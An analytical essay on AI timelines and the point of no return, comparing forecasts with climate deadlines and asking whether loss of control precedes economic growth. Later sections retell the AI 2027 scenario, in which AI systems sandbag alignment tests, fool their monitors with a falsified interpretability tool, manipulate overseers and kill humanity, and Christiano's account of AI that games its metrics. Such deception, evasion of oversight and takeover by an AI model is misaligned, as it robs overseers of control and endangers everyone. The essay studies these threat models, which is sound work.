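One critic on LessWrong thought the title "AI 2027" would attract attention in 2025 but damage the scenario's credibility in 2027. Another reader thought the title would make little difference, because nobody would hold it against the authors if AI had changed the world enough by the end of 2027, and if it hadn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have protected their credibility.

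This reply leaves out the case where forecasters are roughly right about what happens but wrong about when. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of their own forecasts, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), suggests that this could easily occur. It found that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the project's estimate was 70% to 90%. Many people may stop listening in January 2028, even though forecasts that AI would do all this within five years could look impressive in 2029.

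Honest forecasters also revise their dates in both directions, which can look like indecision. Three months after the stories about a delay, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's timelines shortened slightly again in August.

AI companies risk their credibility in the same way. Anthropic had predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that this would be clearly proven wrong by the middle of that year. It was also unclear whether Anthropic thought its prediction was more likely than not to come true.

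### Seventy-nine climate forecasts

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a Carnegie Mellon University press release. About 43% of the forecasts included no statement of uncertainty about the date. On average, the catastrophe was 22 years away in the 11 forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years away in the 68 made later.

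Rode and Fischbeck argue that audiences who see many such failed forecasts will stop trusting the science. That is plausible, but a collection of old forecasts can't show that trust fell. Their evidence about publicity is better. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for other people. The public therefore tends to hear from whoever sounds most certain. A forecast that gives only "2027" has the same advantage over one that gives a distribution running past 2050.

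Forecasters may lose less credibility after an unlikely outcome if they gave its probability as a number. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, asked 291 people to read a volcanologist's forecast about an eruption. Some read that the lava was "unlikely" to travel a certain distance, others read that there was a "20% likelihood" that it would, and two more groups read both expressions, in different orders. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone further than that distance. Ratings fell in every group, least for the number alone and most for the word alone.

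The experiment supports giving probabilities along with dates, but it was about an unlikely event that happened. The usual worry about timelines is that a likely event doesn't happen on time. Participants also saw the probability directly, while newspapers may leave it out.

Rode and Fischbeck's examples suggest that predicting a point of no return is no safer for a forecaster's reputation than predicting a visible event, even though nothing visible has to happen on the day. They count Prince Charles among the failed forecasters because he repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted in time, and set a new date when the old one passed. People treated such warnings as wrong even though the collapse could come much later, so its absence didn't disprove them.

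Forecasts of an AI point of no return could receive the same treatment. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a point of no return by 2030. The AI Futures Project later used this forecast as that month's entry in its history of his AGI medians. If his own colleagues treat it as an AGI forecast, newspapers probably will too. If 2030 then passed without AGI, he would have to either admit a mistake he may not have made or claim that the point of no return had passed without anyone noticing, which would sound like an excuse.

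### Acting as if there will be no other chance

Someone who believes this year is the last chance to prevent a catastrophe can justify almost anything that slightly improves the odds. A company might skip safety tests to beat a less careful rival, or a government might take emergency powers and keep them.

People who plan around a forecast deadline often ignore the chance that the date is wrong. Suppose a researcher can do an extra half-year's work this year by exhausting herself, but will then be unable to work for a year and a half. She gains half a year of useful work if this year is the last chance to contribute, but loses a year overall if she would have had at least another year and a half. She should do it only if she is more than two-thirds sure that this is the last year, and very few forecasters are that sure of any year.

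The most developed version of this argument in climate policy is *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019). In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) said that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. Newspapers turned the first year of that range into a 12-year deadline for avoiding catastrophe. Similarly, the date people remembered from *AI 2027* was an early year in a wide distribution.

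Asayama and colleagues feared that politicians could use the sense of emergency a deadline creates to justify authoritarian government or solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). They also thought that people short of time borrow more of it without considering the consequences. Geoengineering could hold temperatures down while emissions continued, but someone would eventually have to remove the extra carbon. A short ban on training AI models could also leave a problem for later if companies spent it stockpiling chips, because progress might leap forward when the ban ended.

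Many critics of the 12-year climate deadline expected it to make people despair. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested this in an experiment with more than 1,000 people from an online panel, described in the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. They randomly assigned participants to read a news article that gave a deadline, one that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, or nothing.

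People who read the deadline article saw climate change as a greater threat than those who read nothing did, and they were more willing to make it a government priority. They were also more confident that they could do something about it, individually and together. The article refuting the deadline raised confidence too, but it didn't produce a significant increase in political support. Kohl and Stenhouse found no evidence of people giving up.

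The result is evidence against the claim that deadlines always cause despair. But the main comparisons were with people who had read nothing, so reading about climate change at all could explain part of the effect. The experiment also tested only one article, so it doesn't show how people feel after ten years of countdowns.

Stating the time left seems to attract more attention than giving a date. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) describes research in which Ozlem Tetik and David Faro compared phrases such as "within 20 years" with phrases such as "by 2046". Stating the time left made environmental threats feel closer and increased support for action. In one study, it raised readers' engagement with an article by 25%, according to London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*.

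Many people don't take in a deadline at all. The IPCC had said that global emissions needed to peak by 2025 to keep a realistic chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. University of East Anglia researchers asked British MPs, and members of the public in Britain and three other countries, when emissions had to peak. Tyndall Centre's *MPs and public overestimate time left for climate action study finds* reports that both groups overestimated the time left. For most of the public, forgetting a deadline may be a bigger problem than panicking about it.

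We can't infer much about drastic acts from these surveys and experiments, because they measure the average reader, and a single frightened government or reckless company might be enough to do serious damage. People working on AI risk are also exposed to timelines far more than the participants were. Elmore thought timelines could badly frighten people new to the field without helping them act. The person who disagreed with her about forecasting replied that a specific forecast can help people see that there is something to do when they have only a vague sense that disaster is inevitable.

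Any forecast that dangerous AI will arrive soon can make people desperate, but a forecast of a point of no return is more likely to. A forecast of AGI in 2030 leaves open whether people can still affect the outcome in 2031, while a forecast that they lose their influence in 2030 implies that nothing they save for later will make a difference.

### Believing it is already too late

Someone who thinks the point of no return has passed may stop working on safety. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive largely avoid this danger, because learning that AGI exists would probably make most people work harder on safety.

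In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020. When the three years were up, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked, "Now what?" Anyone who had taken the warning literally might have decided that the Paris goals were no longer worth pursuing.

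*The hard road back from overshoot*, a *Nature Climate Change* feature, describes how the climate policy debate has moved on to managing temperatures above 1.5°C and trying to bring them back down. This is some evidence that people can keep working after passing a famous threshold. Cutting emissions helps on either side of that threshold because every fraction of a degree adds to the damage. After an AI takeover, there might be nothing comparable to do, because more effort would achieve very little if AI systems could defeat every attempt to correct them.

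Nobody would know for certain that control had been lost. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that it has been, and that her work would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point if it hasn't. Her work still reduces the chance by a tenth of a point on average. Whether that is the best use of her time depends on what else she could do, so believing that it's probably too late isn't enough reason to stop.

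The name "point of no return" also sounds more hopeless than Kokotajlo's definition, in which the group has lost only *most* of its influence. The point can be invisible, so people who wrongly believe it has passed may see no evidence that they are mistaken. If enough of the people who could have prevented the catastrophe give up for this reason, the belief could become true.

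## Whether control is lost before or after AI transforms the economy

In "Against GDP as a metric", Kokotajlo argued that economic growth can't serve as a warning that people are about to lose control, because they might lose it years before the economy speeds up, or years after. Normal growth would mean people still had time only if rapid growth always came first. Paul Christiano and many others expect the economy to speed up first. If they are right, someone who waits for rapid growth before acting may still have time, but if control is lost first, that person will act too late.

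### Two capabilities and two delays

Kokotajlo thought it unlikely that anything except AI would make the world economy grow much faster within about twenty years, though space mining, fusion power or 3D printing might do so in principle. Faster growth would therefore follow some advance in AI, after a delay while companies build products and customers adopt them. An AI-induced point of no return would also follow some advance in AI after a delay, but both the advance and the delay could be different.

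We can write his argument as two sums:

date of lost control = arrival of takeover-relevant AI + delay until people lose control

date of faster growth = arrival of growth-relevant AI + delay until growth speeds up

"Takeover-relevant" is a loose label, since it would cover AI that merely ruins public debate. Kokotajlo defines faster growth as about 9% a year or more, which is roughly three times the present rate but less than half the rate in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

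Suppose AI able to take over arrives in 2030 and needs one year to put the outcome beyond human control. Suppose also that AI able to speed up the economy arrives in 2029 but needs five years to spread. People would then lose control in 2031, three years before growth speeds up in 2034, even though the economically useful AI came first.

All of these dates would be uncertain. Suppose the time from losing control to the economic transformation follows a bell curve with an average of three years and a standard deviation of three years. The probability that people lose control first is then about 84%. If the takeover needed four years instead of one, both events would have an expected date of 2034 and the probability would be 50%.

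Economic growth would be a poor warning sign of lost control in either case. The chance that loss of control and economic transformation come within a year of each other is only about 16% with the original numbers, and about 26% when both have the same expected date.

Kokotajlo thinks uncertainty favours his view, because anyone who expects the events to come close together has to show that the two kinds of AI will arrive at similar times and that the delays after them will also be similar. Uncertainty does support his claim that growth is a poor guide to when people lose control, but it doesn't help to establish which comes first. If the standard deviation in the example were six years, the chance that people lose control first would fall from 84% to 69%, and with even more uncertainty it would approach 50%. Anyone who thinks people will probably lose control first needs specific reasons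 to expect dangerous AI early, a short delay after it, or a long delay before growth.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo claimed only that the point of no return was "reasonably likely" to come before faster economic growth. When he later reviewed the post, he wrote that the point of no return "will probably come before" faster growth, and that most of the risk from AI comes from scenarios where it does.

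### How people could lose control first

The post gave eight kinds of scenario and allowed for others that he hadn't thought of. Some change more than one term in the sums, but we can group them by their main effect:

| Main effect | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Takeover-relevant AI arrives earlier | AI learns the skills for politics or war before those for speeding up an economy; people who dismiss AI risk use AI tools to win the argument; persuasion tools damage society's ability to reason; AI makes it easier to cause a global catastrophe |
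| People lose control sooner after it arrives | A misaligned AI only has to neutralise its opponents |
| Growth takes longer to speed up | Rival superpowers keep their best AI off the market |
| The two kinds of AI arrive close together | All the important skills improve at once in a fast takeoff; AI research moves so quickly that dangerous AI overtakes useful AI before companies have deployed it |

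Taking power might be easier than speeding up the economy, partly because of price. New abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems, and companies automate most jobs only once AI is cheaper than a worker. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price, a working year of 2,000 hours would cost $20 million, so the AI would replace almost nobody. But a rich political faction could run one copy day and night at human speed for about $88 million a year.

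If its developers' safety method has failed, an AI might also take control without conquering anyone, just by convincing the people in charge that the method worked and that the critics are paranoid. Kokotajlo thought this might be easy because many respected people would already be saying the same and the critics in 2020 were a tiny group. There are more critics now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. A misaligned AI would have to reassure more people, including some who could order a shutdown, so this route to lost control would probably take longer than Kokotajlo first thought.

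Useful AI could also arrive first but have too little time to affect the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's prediction that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Davidson expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. If the growth-relevant AI in the invented example could do 20% of jobs in 2029, significantly superhuman AI would exist by 2033, a year before growth sped up.

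Kokotajlo also sketched an argument that economic growth is a bad proxy whether or not the important skills arrive together. If they do, AI quickly goes from being able to do nothing important to being able to do everything, and people lose control before the economy has time to change much. If they don't, the skills that speed up the economy could come before or after the dangerous ones.

Suppose both kinds of AI in the example arrive in 2030, so only the delays of one year and five years matter. The average gap is then four years, with less uncertainty because the arrival dates can't differ. If the standard deviation falls to two years as a result, the chance that people lose control first is about 98%. However, this result depends on AI being able to take over much faster than it spreads through the economy. If AI had to spread through the economy to take over, both events would depend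 on the same process, and growth would be a reasonable proxy for loss of control.

### The colonial precedent

Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as evidence that power can change hands before growth speeds up. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and could coerce many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia. He thinks other peoples could do little by then to prevent European dominance. Yet world output still seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

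Christiano has described slow takeoff as like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the changes of the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years. On this analogy, people could lose control well before the growth figures changed, even in a slow takeoff.

Small groups made some of these conquests very quickly. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers but by 1513 had carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

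Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors had better technology, but not overwhelmingly better, and that they also had better strategy and diplomacy. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. An AI could similarly help one group of people defeat another and end up ruling both.

Smallpox was spreading through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After critics raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He dropped that limit after reading three long histories. Afonso is better evidence for the general claim because neither plague nor civil war helped him, though he wanted to hold ports rather than conquer empires. Peru is weaker evidence that takeovers can be fast than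 it first seems, since the Spanish didn't fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

A commenter under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also disputed Kokotajlo's claim about growth, arguing that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population had grown by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, enough to double it over that period. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied by about 4,000, but common estimates are closer to 50. The commenter compared the colonial period to a future in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7, with obviously strange events during the second doubling.

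Kokotajlo replied that, judging by figures for world output, an observer could not reasonably have suspected a new era of growth until 1700. Most of the conquest had already happened by then. But he agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure, because it should speed up first. By the end of the exchange, he thought the precedent supported a gap between growth and lost control less strongly than he had believed.

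He also wasn't sure what the colonial equivalent of AI misalignment would be. And he thought the internet might correspond to sailing ships and AI to steam engines, in which case the equivalent of the colonial period has already begun.

The precedent of European conquest makes it plausible that societies can lose their independence while world output grows slowly. But Europeans had ocean-going ships centuries before useful steam engines, which left plenty of time for conquest before the industrial revolution. AI might provide the means of conquest and of growth within a few years of each other, or in the same system.

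### The case for growth first

Christiano expects AI to improve gradually enough for the economy to react. He argues that someone will have AI that can make world output grow by perhaps 50% a year, probably years before anyone has AI that can make it grow by 100%. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

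Even in a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it, people could lose control before the four-year doubling of output is complete. For the economy to transform first, growth also has to follow capability quickly. Christiano argued to Kokotajlo that companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier products, so they could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better system exists. In his review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo called Christiano's examples helpful but said that they hadn't significantly changed his position.

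Shorter product cycles could make a large difference. In the invented example, cutting the delay before growth from five years to two would bring faster growth forward to 2031, the same year that people lose control, and either would be about equally likely to come first.

Another argument that growth will come first is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so we should expect some economic acceleration before the danger arrives. Kokotajlo answered that a few useful products wouldn't speed up the world economy. AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and by then it might also have automated enough tasks to make at least one point of no return possible.

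The strength of this answer depends on how many skills a takeover requires. Suppose people could lose control in five ways, each needing different skills, and AI has mastered a random 30% of all skills. If each way needs one skill, AI has about an 83% chance of being capable of at least one. If each needs three, the chance is only about 13%. Persuasion might be close to a single skill, whereas a military takeover would also need planning, hacking and control of weapons.

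Growth and lost control could also come at about the same time because both depend on AI spreading through society. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, places the point of no return at the time when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that tried to eliminate them. He thinks this probably requires superhuman AI already in wide use, or a much more powerful superintelligence with an unknown amount of use.

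He gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes less than three years after AGI and a 50% chance that it comes less than ten years after. He gives the same figures for what he calls the "diffusion gap", the delay between AI being able to do most knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. He puts the point of no return at around the same time.

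Alexander calls his estimate "hand-wavey", and he thinks superhuman persuasion could bring the point of no return forward. He also defines that point more demandingly than Kokotajlo does. An AI must be able to eliminate humanity and survive, so it needs a way to produce power and operate data centres afterwards. People who work on AI risk could lose most of their influence long before an AI could do that.

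### AI that still needs people

Ajeya Cotra suggested in January 2026 that forecasters should predict when AI will no longer need people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they rely on, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. AI that wiped out humanity before reaching this point would eventually shut down as its equipment failed. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

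The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it much later. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% to 20% chance it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are more likely to be limited by their software than their hardware, so better AI could make them useful quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough. Human hands have a remarkable sense of touch, and people can work for decades, whereas a robot whose motor fails every week would cost too much to run. He had also watched the company Starship develop delivery robots that seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company was much larger, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

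Cotra thinks AI would need millions of robot bodies, while Lee talks about 100 million to a billion, so they could agree about the growth of robot production and still give dates years apart. Suppose manufacturers build 10,000 humanoid robots this year, double production every year, and none of the robots wears out. They will have built about 5 million by the end of the ninth year, but won't reach 100 million until the fourteenth.

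Lee also doubts that AI would have all the practical knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that are hard to write down. Cotra replies that companies will have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more intelligent AI could learn the rest by experimenting.

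Robots that could run mines, power stations and chip factories without people would almost certainly speed up economic growth. If AI becomes self-sufficient through such robots, faster growth should come before AI can eliminate humanity and survive. Cotra also allows that superintelligent AI might use laboratory research to develop tiny self-replicating machines, and so become self-sufficient without first automating the ordinary economy.

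But Planned Obsolescence considers it plausible that AI could take over and stay in power while still depending on people for important physical work. Colonial rulers also depended heavily on the labour of the people they had conquered. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could cheaply do everything humans can, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

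People's work gives them power over AI only if they can refuse to do it. Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today, and she would like someone to map the production of AI in detail and track the number as it falls. If AI needed only a few thousand people, it might rely on a small group that it had coerced or that had chosen to help it. Lee doubts the number will fall that low without much better robots, because the remaining human tasks are in so many places. A mine in Chile, for instance, needs someone on site.

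We would learn more about human control from a count of this kind than from GDP, but only if we also knew whether those people could act together. For example, a thousand power-station operators have more power than ten million other workers if the operators will strike and the others won't.

### Economic evidence from 2026

By October 2026, AI companies had large revenues, but world growth was still far below Kokotajlo's 9%. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to one source in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue was about 0.1% of world output.

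An industry this small can grow extremely quickly without much effect on the economy as a whole. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part is 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total growth is still below 4% in the fourth year, but it passes 9% in the eighth and 30% in the tenth. Today's revenue is therefore equally consistent with an economic boom in the 2030s and with people losing control before the boom becomes visible.

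Investment affects output sooner, because building a data centre counts towards GDP while the work is going on. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* put the four companies' planned increase in capital spending at 77%, or about $315 billion. That is less than 0.3% of world output, and not all of it is for AI. The spending shows that companies expect large profits, which is some evidence that economic effects will follow. But it also gives future AI systems more computing power, so it could bring dangerous capabilities forward too.

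AI is spreading through ordinary businesses more slowly. The share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach 50%. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

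Large productivity gains on one task may raise a business's output much less. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on software development. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Testing and other work that AI sped up less may have held programmers up, and users may not have wanted much more software.

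The figures on adoption and productivity support a fairly long delay before growth. Alexander's median for the diffusion gap is ten years. He bases this partly on personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most jobs, and on early AI having spread faster. The figures are much weaker evidence about how quickly AI is improving. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* pointed out that obstacles to economic impact are a reason to doubt a slow takeoff with large economic effects, but not a slow takeoff without them.

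People are more likely to lose control before AI transforms the economy if AI improves quickly but adoption is slow. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to go from doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. In most of his projected futures, superhuman AI therefore exists before human-level AI has finished spreading.

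Some potentially dangerous abilities have already appeared while economic growth is still normal. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI agents had already broken into another company's systems during a test in July.

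These results support Kokotajlo's suggestion that AI may learn some skills useful for a takeover before it can speed up the economy. They don't show that AI has all the skills it would need for a takeover, or that people can no longer stop it. OpenAI was still able to pause some of its training for two weeks that summer.

The evidence from 2026 does not yet show whether people will lose control of AI before or after it transforms the economy. If growth passed 9% while governments could still shut down any AI system they chose, the economic transformation would have come first. If people lost control first, growth could stay at 3% for years afterwards, with nothing unusual for economists to report.

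## Where scenario forecasts place the last chance to change course

The evidence from 2026 leaves open whether people would lose control before or after the economy takes off, but anyone who writes a detailed AI takeover scenario has to choose. The scenario will also contain, whether or not the writer intended it, a last moment when people could have changed the outcome. We can therefore compare scenarios by when that moment passes and how long afterward the takeover becomes obvious.

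### The vote in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, branches in October 2027, when one decision at OpenBrain leads to either a good ending or a bad one. OpenBrain is a fictional company that stands for whichever American company is ahead. DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival, is two months behind.

By then OpenBrain has an AI system called Agent-4. One copy working at human speed is better at AI research than any person, and the company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, so each week brings roughly a year of progress. The speed-up would be larger if the copies didn't have to share limited computing power for their experiments.

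OpenBrain's staff can barely follow this work. Agent-4 largely runs the company day to day and handles its computer security. Copies of an older system, Agent-3, check every line of code Agent-4 writes, but Agent-4 is much more intelligent and can make itself look good to them.

Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. It intends to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's written rules. It does not need to escape, because OpenBrain will have it design Agent-5 as long as the company trusts it.

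In September, the safety team notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a neural network worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to, but the probes often raise false alarms.

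The team has also trained some models to be misaligned on purpose, and found that its usual methods wouldn't reliably detect or remove the problem. So Agent-4 could be deceiving the company without anyone knowing, but all the evidence that it is doing so is circumstantial. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote that they find it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, in which case there would be no vote.

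A whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public is furious. In response, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

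The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending. Two members switching their votes would reverse either result.

### The two endings

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-5 starts work inside the company in November. It is better at office politics than any group of people, and it knows what evidence would make the committee trust it. For example, it builds a tool for reading AI systems' thoughts that passes every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

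In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, senior politicians and military leaders have access to Agent-5 by December, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. They write that December was "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

Nothing looks wrong for a long time. In 2028, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, economic growth becomes "stratospheric", and the American and Chinese armed forces both hand over more of their work to AI. In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish but actually serves the misaligned systems that designed it. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

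The open takeover in 2030 therefore comes about two and a half years after the last month of human control, and two years and eight months after the vote. By late 2029, everyone already knows that the AIs could easily overpower humans. People don't resist because the AIs have treated them well so far, and each peaceful week makes them more confident.

The order of events also fits Kokotajlo's view that economic growth is a poor warning sign. When the committee votes, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment is still within its historic range. GDP is "ballooning" by December 2027, so the boom begins at about the time people lose control.

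In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to write to each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times as many alignment experts. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 saved on different dates. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict each other, and the company finally has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

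OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and would notice any plotting. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then, and OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. The president then merges the other leading American AI projects into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By January 2028, the enlarged company has an aligned system, Safer-2.

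The committee has the same information in both endings when it votes. A vote to slow down gives the researchers time to investigate further while Agent-4 is less able to interfere. This makes the slowdown valuable even if most members think Agent-4 is probably safe. They can resume if the investigation finds nothing, although they might lose their lead.

### Whether the vote is a point of no return

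Even in the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible chance to change course two months after the vote. They also write that in December people could still probably "pull the plug" if they tried. Agent-5 avoids an open coup for that reason and works to make sure that nobody wants to try, so people lose the will to switch it off while they still can.

The date also depends on whose influence we are measuring, though the groups in the scenario lose most of their influence over roughly five months. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors ask for immediate regulation to slow the company down, but the president already supports OpenBrain. The safety team loses its best chance in the October vote. In November, China's leader offers major concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but the president refuses because America is winning. The committee and the president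 keep their influence until about the end of the year.

The slowdown vote doesn't settle the outcome either. Over the next few months, some of OpenBrain's leaders consider using its AI to seize power. In April 2028, the company builds a superintelligence, Safer-4. If it were misaligned, the safety team couldn't find out until it was too late. Some of the team beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind, so the company continues. Things go well because Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

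Even in the hopeful ending, China's leaders lose control about two years before they find out. In January 2028, they choose an alignment method that doesn't slow them down, and it fails. By June, their system, DeepCent-2, is advising the government and has probably been in charge of security at their data centres for some time. In July, it secretly makes a deal with Safer-4. The leaders discover the betrayal around 2030, when their AI systems sabotage their attempt to suppress protests and help to overthrow them.

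The way the team wrote the scenario also suggests that the vote is partly a storytelling device. They wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then went back to the vote and wrote a second ending in which humans stay in control. In an 80,000 Hours podcast video, one of them describes the result as "one and a half" possible futures. According to the AI Futures Project's notes, the second ending was harder to write because the team was aiming for a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

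AI 2027 presents its race ending as a best guess at what will happen and its slowdown ending as a best attempt at a rescue that starts in October 2027. It treats slowing down as the better choice at the vote, but it doesn't recommend that governments wait until then or copy what follows. The close 6–4 votes in the two endings are not an estimate that slowing down is about as likely as racing.

The team has also run more than 30 tabletop exercises, in which people play out the development of AGI, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Each lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the AI's weights. The team chose that month because it was the last one that felt "anywhere close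 to a robust prediction".

From that starting point, the exercises have ended in very different ways. Governments sometimes leave the leading company in charge and sometimes intervene. The AI may be aligned or misaligned. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few exercises have ended in a world war. This is some evidence that what people do after April 2027 could matter a great deal. But human players can't reliably imitate a system more intelligent than all of them, so the exercises are better evidence of how governments and companies might behave than of when an AI could defeat them.

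### Other scenarios

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways of losing control and gives no dates for either. In the first, companies and governments use AI to improve whatever they can measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes. This works well at first. Later, AI systems improve the numbers in ways nobody wanted, for example by discouraging people from reporting crimes, and get better at resisting attempts to fix the problem. As in gradual disempowerment, there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

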